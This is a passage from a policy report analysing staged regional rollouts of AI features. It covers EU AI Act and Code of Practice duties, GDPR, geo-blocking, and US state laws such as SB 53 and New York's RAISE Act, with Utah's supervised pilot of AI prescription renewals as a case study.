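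A government's consent is not enough to make the test fair either. Kenya was the first African country to sign a bilateral health agreement with the United States under America's new global health strategy, but Kenyan courts halted it after a petition argued that it gave foreigners broad access to sensitive health data (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In Rwanda, by contrast, Paul Kagame won the 2024 presidential election with 99% of the vote after the authorities had barred leading critics from standing. Van de Poel wants approval from democratically legitimate bodies, and it is doubtful that Rwanda's government qualifies, even if its health policy is sensible.

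Some governments might even welcome the harm a test causes. Facebook's Explore test cut the audience of independent Serbian journalists, and their government was unlikely to object. Minorities therefore need a way to challenge approval given on behalf of their region, such as a court or an ombudsman who can suspend the test.

### What the company owes the first region

Before the feature launches, the company should tell people, in the languages they speak, that they are in a test and what the company is worried about. WHO's training material for the malaria vaccine left out one such worry, the deaths among girls. For the spending assistant, the company could usefully say that it does not yet know how often fraudulent shops can trick the assistant.

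Someone outside the company should also be able to stop the test. The safety board in the second Penda trial could recommend stopping, which is probably enough when researchers have reputations to protect. A company racing its competitors has more reason to ignore a recommendation, so a local regulator or independent board should have the power to order a rollback.

Compensation is simple when the logs show that the assistant paid a fake shop, but much harder when the harm also happens without the feature. Suppose 50 in every 10,000 users of a voice companion have a mental health crisis, compared with 30 in every 10,000 people in the control group. The company can infer that the companion caused about 20 of the 50 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. If each person has to prove that the companion caused their crisis, most of the 20 will get nothing. A fund that supports all 50 would cost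 more, but the company chose to run the test and can bear that cost more easily than someone recovering from a crisis.

Finally, people who took the early risk should be able to keep a feature that works, at a price they can afford. For software, this can be cheap. Running the model for AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in the second trial, and Penda records just over 1,000 visits a day, so the model would cost roughly $15,000 a year for the whole network. Guaranteeing free access to the model for ten years would cost about $150,000, or 0.3% of what Horizon 1000's backers have committed. Engineering, support and retesting the tool whenever OpenAI replaced the model would add to that.

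## What does European Union law require of a staged rollout?

European Union law does not require companies to release AI features in stages. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats the Union as one market, and most of its duties apply in full from the first European user. A company that starts with 40,000 Europeans therefore does nearly the same legal work as one that starts with 10 million, which gives it a reason to run a small first stage outside the EU.

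### When a launch elsewhere reaches Europe

The Act applies mainly when a company places an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, defines this as "the first making available" of the system or model on that market. Users don't have to pay for it to count. A free pilot in Estonia places the feature on the market of all 27 member states, and opening it in Portugal three months later does not count as placing it on the market again. Calling the pilot a test doesn't change this, because the Act exempts research and testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions.

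The Act also applies when a company puts a system into service, which means supplying it directly to an organisation for first use in the Union or using it there itself. For example, the Act applies to an American company that builds an assistant only for the staff of one Spanish bank.

A launch confined to the United States usually does neither. If a student in Lyon gets in through a VPN, the company probably still has not placed the feature on the Union market, because under EU product law that depends on whether the online offer targets customers there. Refusing European accounts and payment cards would be good evidence that the offer does not target them.

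The Act can still apply to a company outside the Union if its system's output is used in the Union. For example, if a recruiter in Chicago uses an American tool to rank applicants for a job in Berlin, both the recruiter and the toolmaker may have duties under the Act, even though nobody in Europe can open the tool. The Act's reach is less clear when an American asks the spending assistant to book a hotel in Florence and the hotel acts on the assistant's message. The Act's introduction refers to output intended for use in the Union, so an occasional booking by an assistant built for Americans probably falls outside the Act.

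A company can bring a model into Europe by accident. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of how a model reaches the Union market, which include a cloud service, a public catalogue and an API, the interface that lets other software call the model. If an American developer builds a travel app on the company's new model and launches it in Paris, the company keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the Union, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that wants to release a model only in America at first should therefore write that exclusion into its contracts. The rule also gives companies a legal reason to use clauses like the one in Meta's Llama 4 licence.

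### What the most capable models require

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the spending assistant. Every maker must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that leading models now exceed. The maker of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

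These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Makers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can request information, get access to models and have a model recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

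OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose to show compliance through the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. Meta refused to sign it, so it has to meet the same legal duties by its own methods.

The Code gives eight examples of safeguards, from which a company chooses whatever suits its model. One is staging access to the model, for instance by starting with vetted users and "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". This fairly describes a staged rollout, but the Code does not mention staging by region.

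A company could still write a regional checkpoint into its plans. The Code requires a written risk framework with trigger points for extra tests, and lets the company define those points by criteria such as user access. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a developer run tests before it gives a model new tools or opens it to new teams. A company could easily add opening in a new region to that list. It would then have to check at least once a year whether it had kept to its framework, and record any lapses.

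Before release, the company must complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI. In the report, the company must justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that view would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs after release, the company must update the report.

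The company only has to send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and it does not have to wait for approval. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Europeans could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the Office has the full report. Frances Kelsey, by contrast, could object to thalidomide before it went on sale.

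A new feature can also require a company to reassess a model that is already in Europe. The Code gives access to additional tools as an example of a change that may undermine the original assessment. If a change does undermine it, the company must complete a new assessment before offering the change on the Union market. Connecting a model to millions of bank cards might require reassessment, but only if it added to a large-scale risk, and losses to a few hundred customers would not be enough.

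After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, providing anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums. The company must usually also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules would have given Microsoft a better chance of noticing Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney.

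### Does an incident in another region count?

For the most capable models, it probably does. The Code sets deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights law | 15 days |

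The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. None of these rules specifies where the incident must happen. If the model is on sale in Europe and someone uses it to wreck a power station in Ohio, the company should report it to the EU within two days.

It is less certain whether a company must report incidents that happen before its European launch. The Code covers incidents along a model's entire lifecycle, and METR quotes the Commission's view that this begins with the main training run, long before any release. On that reading, a company that plans to enter Europe should report the Ohio attack even if no European can use the model yet. The company could reply that the Act binds only those who place a model on the Union market, which it has not yet done. But this argument would gain it little, because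 its risk assessment for the European launch must take serious incidents and near misses into account anyway.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are narrower. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or recognising emotions, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Their makers must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred, so the rules do not seem to cover incidents outside the EU.

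The July 2026 amendments may have widened this duty for the largest developers. When one company makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) generally requires the company to report "any serious incidents" to the AI Office, and does not repeat the condition about place. Lawmakers may only have meant to settle which authority receives the reports, so it is hard to predict how the Office will interpret the provision.

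Harm outside the EU can also affect whether a later European release is legal. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lack adequate safeguards. If thousands of users in the first region have already made such images, the company would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable when it released the feature in Europe.

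### Trying a system on people before release

The Act offers two ways to try a system on real people before placing it on the market. One is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company tests a system for a limited time under a plan it has agreed with a public authority. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it does not face fines under the Act, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority can stop the tests if they pose a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

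The other route is real-world testing outside a sandbox, which is open only to high-risk systems. The spending assistant does not seem to be high-risk, but a voice companion that infers people's emotions from their tone of voice would be, so its maker could test it this way. The maker would have to send the authority in each country a plan that sets out the test's geographical reach, participants and length. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test is usually considered approved. It can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by another six if it explains why.

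Participants must give informed consent after learning the test's purpose, how long it will last and any inconvenience it may cause. They can leave at any time without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. The company must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

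These rules require much of what the spending assistant's rollout lacked when judged by Ibo van de Poel's conditions, including approval by a public body and a real chance to refuse. Oddly, they do not apply to the assistant. Its maker can release it to Europeans without asking anyone to consent to a test, because the Act classes it as less risky than the companion.

A company that needs consent can still test the companion's effects on individuals by asking people to join and then choosing at random which of them get it. But the consent requirement makes it hard to study effects on a whole community, such as the damage Facebook's Explore test did to newspapers, because many people will not join. The Act also requires consent only from participants, and not from their children, who may lose a parent's attention to the companion.

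The Digital Omnibus lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as vehicles and machinery, so one country can start before the others. It must first notify the Commission of its framework for the tests. Most of the conditions above still apply, including consent and the time limit. The amendment omits the requirement that the AI system's decisions be reversible, which a driverless car could not meet if it injured someone.

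### The dates that moved in 2026

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the amendments' publication date as 24 July, and they took effect three days later, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The official text changed these dates:

| Rule | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
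| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | None | 2 December 2026 |

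The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the start of the Commission's enforcement. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the amendments also did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. If the spending assistant chats with a hotel clerk, the clerk should therefore know it is not a person.

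The new dates give makers an incentive to release high-risk systems early. If a system is on the Union market before the duties for it begin, its maker is exempt from them until it significantly changes the design. The Digital Omnibus explains that the exemption depends on the date of the first unit, so one lawful unit released in time covers later units of the same type and model.

If the emotion-reading companion opens in the United States on 1 October 2027 and in Europe 90 days later, on 30 December, all the duties for high-risk systems apply from the start. If the company instead launches in Europe 29 days earlier, on 1 December, it avoids those duties for as long as the design stays much the same. In this case, the law penalises the company for waiting to see how the companion affects Americans. The exemption may not last long, because companies often redesign AI features. It is also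 unclear what "one unit" means for a service that runs on the company's servers.

Until December 2027, the companion's maker also has little legal reason to use the Act's system of consent and supervised testing, because it can release the product without meeting the high-risk duties.

### Data protection, competition and liability

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring official review before release. It applies when a company offers a service to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there. If a feature is likely to put those people's rights at high risk, the company must assess the risk before it starts processing their data. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult a data protection authority, which has eight weeks to reply and can take another six.

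The GDPR also affects how a company monitors a rollout. Engineers in California need European users' logs to spot faults, but the agreement that makes it easy to send personal data to the United States is legally vulnerable. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) explains that an EU court upheld the agreement in September 2025 but considered only the facts as of July 2023, before the Trump administration dismissed members of the American body that oversees surveillance. The ruling has been appealed, and if the appeal succeeds, companies may need to analyse more of their European logs in Europe.

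The Digital Markets Act makes it hard for a company that controls a phone's operating system to give its own assistant a head start in Europe, as the dispute over Siri AI showed. The law allows security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, so a security test for every assistant would be easier to defend than a head start. CFG reports that the Commission decided in April 2026 not to create a separate category for AI services under this law. A developer without a dominant platform is therefore generally free to choose the order of regions in which it releases its assistant.

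The Digital Services Act also requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks of a new function before deploying it, if it is likely to have a critical effect on harms such as the spread of illegal content. This applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X should have done such an assessment for Grok's image tools. The rule does not cover an AI companion in its own app, which is a large gap because such an app can do serious harm without anyone sharing its output.

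The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's servers. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can be physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data. The voice companion could easily cause such harm. Money that the spending assistant sends to a fake shop is probably a purely financial loss, which the directive leaves to other laws.

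Courts can presume that a product caused the damage if technical complexity makes causation excessively hard to prove, but the claimant must still show that the product likely caused it. The presumption may not help users in the earlier example, where the companion caused about 20 of 50 mental health crises. The chance that it caused any particular crisis is about 40%, so a court that takes "likely" to mean more than 50% could reject all 50 claims.

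The directive's most important provision for a staged rollout is a defence that usually lets makers avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Launching elsewhere first gives a company more chance to fix its product before releasing it in Europe, but makes this defence harder to argue if it doesn't. If American users reported psychotic episodes in January, the company can't claim at its European launch in April that the danger was undiscoverable.

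### Can a company open in Estonia before Portugal?

The AI Act does not stop a company from starting in one member state, but the Geo-blocking Regulation of 2018 makes it hard to exclude customers in the others. Under the regulation, a trader can't refuse to sell an automated online service to customers because of their nationality or where in the Union they live. The company may design an offer for Estonians, but if it sells the spending assistant there, a customer in Portugal can ask to buy it on the same terms. The regulation also covers indirect methods of exclusion, such as filtering people by network address or by the country of their payment card, and it has no general exception for safety trials.

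The law excludes transport, health care and financial services, so a driverless taxi company can open in a single city. It covers services for sale, so it may not apply to free features such as Google's AI Overviews. Lawmakers wrote it with services like web hosting and online shops in mind, so a court might be sympathetic to a short safety trial, but a company can't count on that.

A company has safer ways to start small. It could offer the assistant only in Estonian, which would attract few customers in Portugal without excluding anyone based on where they live. If the system is high-risk, the company could run an approved real-world test, which would give it a legal reason to refuse people in countries whose authorities had not approved the test. Or it could give the assistant to a random 1% of subscribers across the Union, which would also provide the best control group.

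A company would gain little under the AI Act by choosing a country with a lenient regulator. The 2026 amendments generally make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems that a developer builds on its own model, wherever in the Union they are released. If a system harms people in Estonia, the Estonian authority can ask the Office to step in, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. By then, a company with a three-month observation period could already have released the system in the next country.

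### America on day 0, Europe on day 90

An American company that has signed the Code might build the spending assistant on a new frontier model, then release the model and the assistant in the United States on 5 January 2027 and in the EU on 5 April.

| Day | Date | Main duties under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | During training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computing threshold; settle the risk framework within four weeks of that notice |
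| 0 | 5 January | None triggered by the American launch itself, if contracts and account checks exclude the Union |
| 76 | 22 March | Last day to have settled the framework, whatever the date of the notice |
| 90 | 5 April | Have a representative in the EU; complete the risk assessments; deliver the Model Report or an interim version; tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| After 90 | From 5 April | Monitor the model; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days; accept liability under the new directive |
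| 273 | 5 October | Update the Model Report, if this is still one of the company's most capable models and its capabilities have changed |

The company planned to watch its first users for 90 days, but it has to finish its European risk assessment by the end of the same 90 days. The assessment will therefore draw on perhaps 60 or 70 days of American evidence, and many customers won't yet have disputed their March payments. If the company also has to consult a data protection authority, the consultation can take up to 14 weeks, or 98 days, so the company should request it at least eight days before the American launch. A company that wants to use the first region's results would do better to open in Europe on day 150 or later.

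### Does the law reward going last?

EU law mainly encourages companies to hold the first stage outside Europe. Suppose the assessments and legal work cost €2 million. That comes to €50 per person for a first stage of 40,000 Europeans, but only 20 cents per person for 10 million. A company that might abandon the feature after three months has good reason to test it first in a country where a small trial is cheaper, and to pay for European compliance only once it knows the feature works. Sandboxes were supposed to make small European trials easier, but member states now have until August 2027 to open them.

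EU law gives companies much less reason to delay a launch. A delay gives the company time to fix faults, but it also leaves regulators and courts with a record of what the company knew. A company that waits until after December 2027 to release a high-risk system also loses the exemption for systems released earlier.

Going last gives Europeans the same basic trade-off as waiting for a new drug. The tests that shape the feature also leave out European banks, languages and fraudsters, and European regulators learn about the feature later. Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein make a related criticism in a study described in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*. They call the EU's rules a "rigidity trap" and argue that American states leave more room to learn from experience by regulating one problem at a time.

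The Digital Omnibus gives this criticism some support. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, not because the rules had been tried and had worked badly. The criticism applies less to the Code of Practice, under which companies revise their frameworks as evidence comes in and may use new methods that work as well or better.

The EU could benefit more from going last if the AI Office routinely asked for the first region's results, including the company's gate and whether the feature passed it. The Code already requires companies to consider incidents and near misses, but it does not require a comparison with a control group. The Office would also need to discourage companies from opening to the whole Union at once on day 90, because a good record in America is weak evidence about fraud in Europe. Starting with a random share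 of Europeans would limit that risk, and neither the AI Act nor the Geo-blocking Regulation prevents it.

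## How do American state laws shape where a feature can launch?

American state laws affect a rollout in three ways. Some apply to a model's developer wherever it launches. Others restrict a feature inside the state, so a company may decide not to launch there. A few states invite companies to try a feature under supervision, and Utah has used such a programme to stage the release of an AI system that renews prescriptions.

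### California and New York regulate the developer

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the law applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model and places its heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

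California requires every developer of a frontier AI model to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified version. The report gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a framework for managing those risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The state does not have to approve any of these documents before the model is released.

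New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law. The largest practical difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also highlights.

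| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Documents due by release | Safety framework (large developers), transparency report | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

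A developer cannot avoid SB 53 by launching outside California first. The law treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, and it sets no condition on where that party is. A first release in New Zealand would therefore trigger the transparency report, as would most trusted-access releases. A court might hesitate to apply the law to a company with no link to California, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

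New York's law leaves developers slightly more room to avoid it. The original version covered models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports that the amended version does too. A developer could in theory avoid the law by staying out of New York altogether, but it would lose a market of about 20 million people. If some of its engineers work in Manhattan, it may still be developing the model in the state.

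So neither law gives a company a reason to prefer one state over another. The laws also barely apply to a feature like the spending assistant, since a few hundred emptied bank accounts would fall far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. And if the assistant's maker rents its model from another company, the duties fall on that company.

### Therapy apps, companions and faces

Laws on particular uses affect where features launch. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy and from making therapeutic decisions without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada had already barred companies from offering AI built to provide professional mental health care, or from claiming that their AI can provide it. Utah's milder 2025 law requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI and limits what the company may do with users' personal information.

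The makers of Ash, an AI therapy app, responded to the ban by blocking users in Illinois. People who downloaded the app there got a message urging them to complain to their legislators. General chatbots such as ChatGPT stayed available, although many people discuss their mental health with them. It is unclear whether the ban made anyone in Illinois safer, since it removed a product designed for therapy but left general chatbots in place.

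Companies can comply with state rules for companion chatbots and still launch. Since November 2025, New York has required these chatbots to remind users that they are talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. In January 2026, California added rules for minors, including reminders at least every three hours to take a break, and it lets injured users sue. A company that has built the reminders for California has little reason to switch them off in Ohio, so rules like these tend to change the product more than where it launches.

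Face recognition features have the longest record of being withheld from particular states. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and people can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless. For a first stage of 40,000 users, damages at those rates would total at least $40 million. Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it.

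- In 2018 Google left both states out of a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings.
- In 2022 Meta switched off some face effects on Instagram in both states.
- In December 2025 Amazon's Ring launched Familiar Faces, which lets a doorbell camera recognise visitors, but not in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon.

Ring's feature shows why such laws can be useful. A doorbell's owner can agree to face recognition, but a neighbour walking past hasn't agreed to it. Because Ring bases the exclusion on the camera's location, it protects passers-by in Chicago as well as customers. The painting game posed much less danger, but Google still withheld it. All three companies were apparently avoiding lawsuits rather than waiting for results from other states.

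Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Lawmakers postponed it until June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department joined the case. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will mainly have to tell people when AI plays a significant part in such a decision, and people who lose out will be able to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. A company could still withhold a feature from Colorado to avoid these requirements, but it has less reason to than under the old law.

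### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, a company can ask the state to set aside a rule that blocks its AI product. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates the terms, and the agency that regulates the product's field must also sign. Since January 2026, Texas has allowed similar trials of up to 36 months. The law firm Hooper Lundy also lists sandboxes, as these programs are called, in Arizona and Delaware.

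Doctronic, a health company, wanted its AI system to renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Patients prove their identity and send a photograph of their medicine label. The system checks a prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4. The system may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances, but its list of about 190 drugs includes antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners.

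The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, which include three stages. Despite the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a similar plan for Nolla Health, which began prescribing acne creams in Utah in autumn 2026.

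| Stage | Doctronic, as signed | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 patients; a doctor approves each renewal first | 100 patients; a doctor approves each prescription first |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients; a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards | 500 patients; a doctor reviews prescriptions daily, afterwards |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

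Before Doctronic can leave the first stage, the signed agreement requires it to show how often its doctors agree with the system, how many requests the system approves and how reliably prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The agreement sets no minimum score for any of these measures, so its conditions are too vague to meet the UK government's standard. This is partly offset because the state must approve Doctronic's move to the next stage.

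Utah later tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, checks on 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets could have let the system renew blood thinners with no doctor checking first. But 250 checks can still miss rare errors. If doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. The state also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

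The second stage may have become weaker at the same time. Under the signed agreement, doctors would review every case for the next 1,000 patients after the first stage, but Dinsmore and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both describe them checking about 10% of cases. If these newer descriptions are right, Utah lengthened the first stage, which catches mistakes before they reach anyone, but gave up most of the second, which was designed to catch mistakes the first stage missed.

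### What the first months showed

After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare reports results for the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing about 72. The reviewing doctor agreed with 66 of those and wanted more information on the other six or so. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with the system on most of them, leaving about two unresolved. The system passed the remaining 28 requests to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in about nine.

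Those figures are encouraging, but the doctors worked for Doctronic, and only the disputed renewals got a second opinion. If a second doctor had also checked the 66 that the first one approved, some of those would probably have been disputed too, so the 97% agreement rate is probably too high. Without a control group, nobody can say whether patients do better or worse than those who renew through a clinic.

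After about three months, Utah reported no known serious incidents (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The disagreements between doctors and the system carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers attacking the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

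### Objections from doctors and lawyers

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it went live. On 20 April 2026, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a request signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that every renewal is a clinical decision and that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

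The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was mostly worried about the later ones. The department added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to examine the data. The board only advises the department, so it could not stop the pilot on its own.

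Researchers raised different criticisms in March. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) objects that the system launched with little evidence of how well it worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. Doctronic had offered the state its own study, in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those cases were urgent-care consultations, not renewals. The article also points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up, and a $4 renewal might end that practice.

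Liability was the most awkward problem. The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for the system. The agreement also protects doctors from discipline if their only role is having their name on a renewal the AI issued. That protection is hard to reconcile with the state's FAQ, which describes licensing standards for doctors in its pilots as "untouched". TechTarget reports that one of the critics, Michelle Mello of Stanford, called the contract murky on who is responsible for injuries.

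Utah acted on much of this. Companies in its pilots may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, announces an independent evaluation and stricter rules on patients' health records, and lists Mello among the state's advisers. Outside evaluators will also review new proposals. It would have been better to settle all this before the first patient, but a small first stage with a doctor checking every case gave the state time to correct its mistakes at little risk to patients.

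The pilot is the clearest example so far of a company releasing an AI feature in stages agreed with a regulator. Utah can end it at any time and for any reason. Users must receive the state's contact details for complaints before they start, so someone with a complaint like Deepa Gupta's about Sydney could send it to the state. The agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and continuing after that required a new decision.

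However, a state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's trials therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening, and its plans could change.

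### Washington's attempt to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not cancel any state law. Only Congress or the courts can do that, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested each federal move since the order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

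In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

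The House draft would probably have changed little about the order in which states get features. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as overriding state laws on AI development. Those plausibly include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply largely regardless of where a company launches. Ash would still have been illegal in Illinois, and Ring would still have faced legal risk over face scans there, because the Illinois laws concern how companies use a technology.

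A broader override would remove many of the legal reasons for leaving states out of a launch. States would also lose the power to stop a feature that was hurting people there, though Congress could give that job to a federal agency. Utah's pilots might well survive, since they relax medical licensing rules, not AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz's separate bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let companies test AI under waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, which is very long for a test. The bill could remove Gerke's objection.

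### Is a state a good unit for staging?

American states resemble each other more than countries do. A spending assistant that works in Utah would handle the same currency, the same card networks and many of the same shops in Arizona. Results from one state should therefore be a better guide to the next than results from Japan would be to Brazil.

There are also enough states for a proper comparison. A company could randomly choose 25 states to get the voice companion first and make the other 25 wait. If states varied as much as the countries in the earlier calculation, the company would need about 860,000 users in each state to detect a 10% rise in signs of psychosis or mania, which is more than Wyoming's population. But states probably vary less, and if the correlation were half as large, about 160,000 users per state would be enough. A popular chatbot might have that many in nearly every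 state.

A launch in a single small state is much less informative. The same test would need 4.5 million users inside one region, and Utah has only about 3.5 million people. California or Texas could supply enough users, but starting there would expose far more people to the feature.

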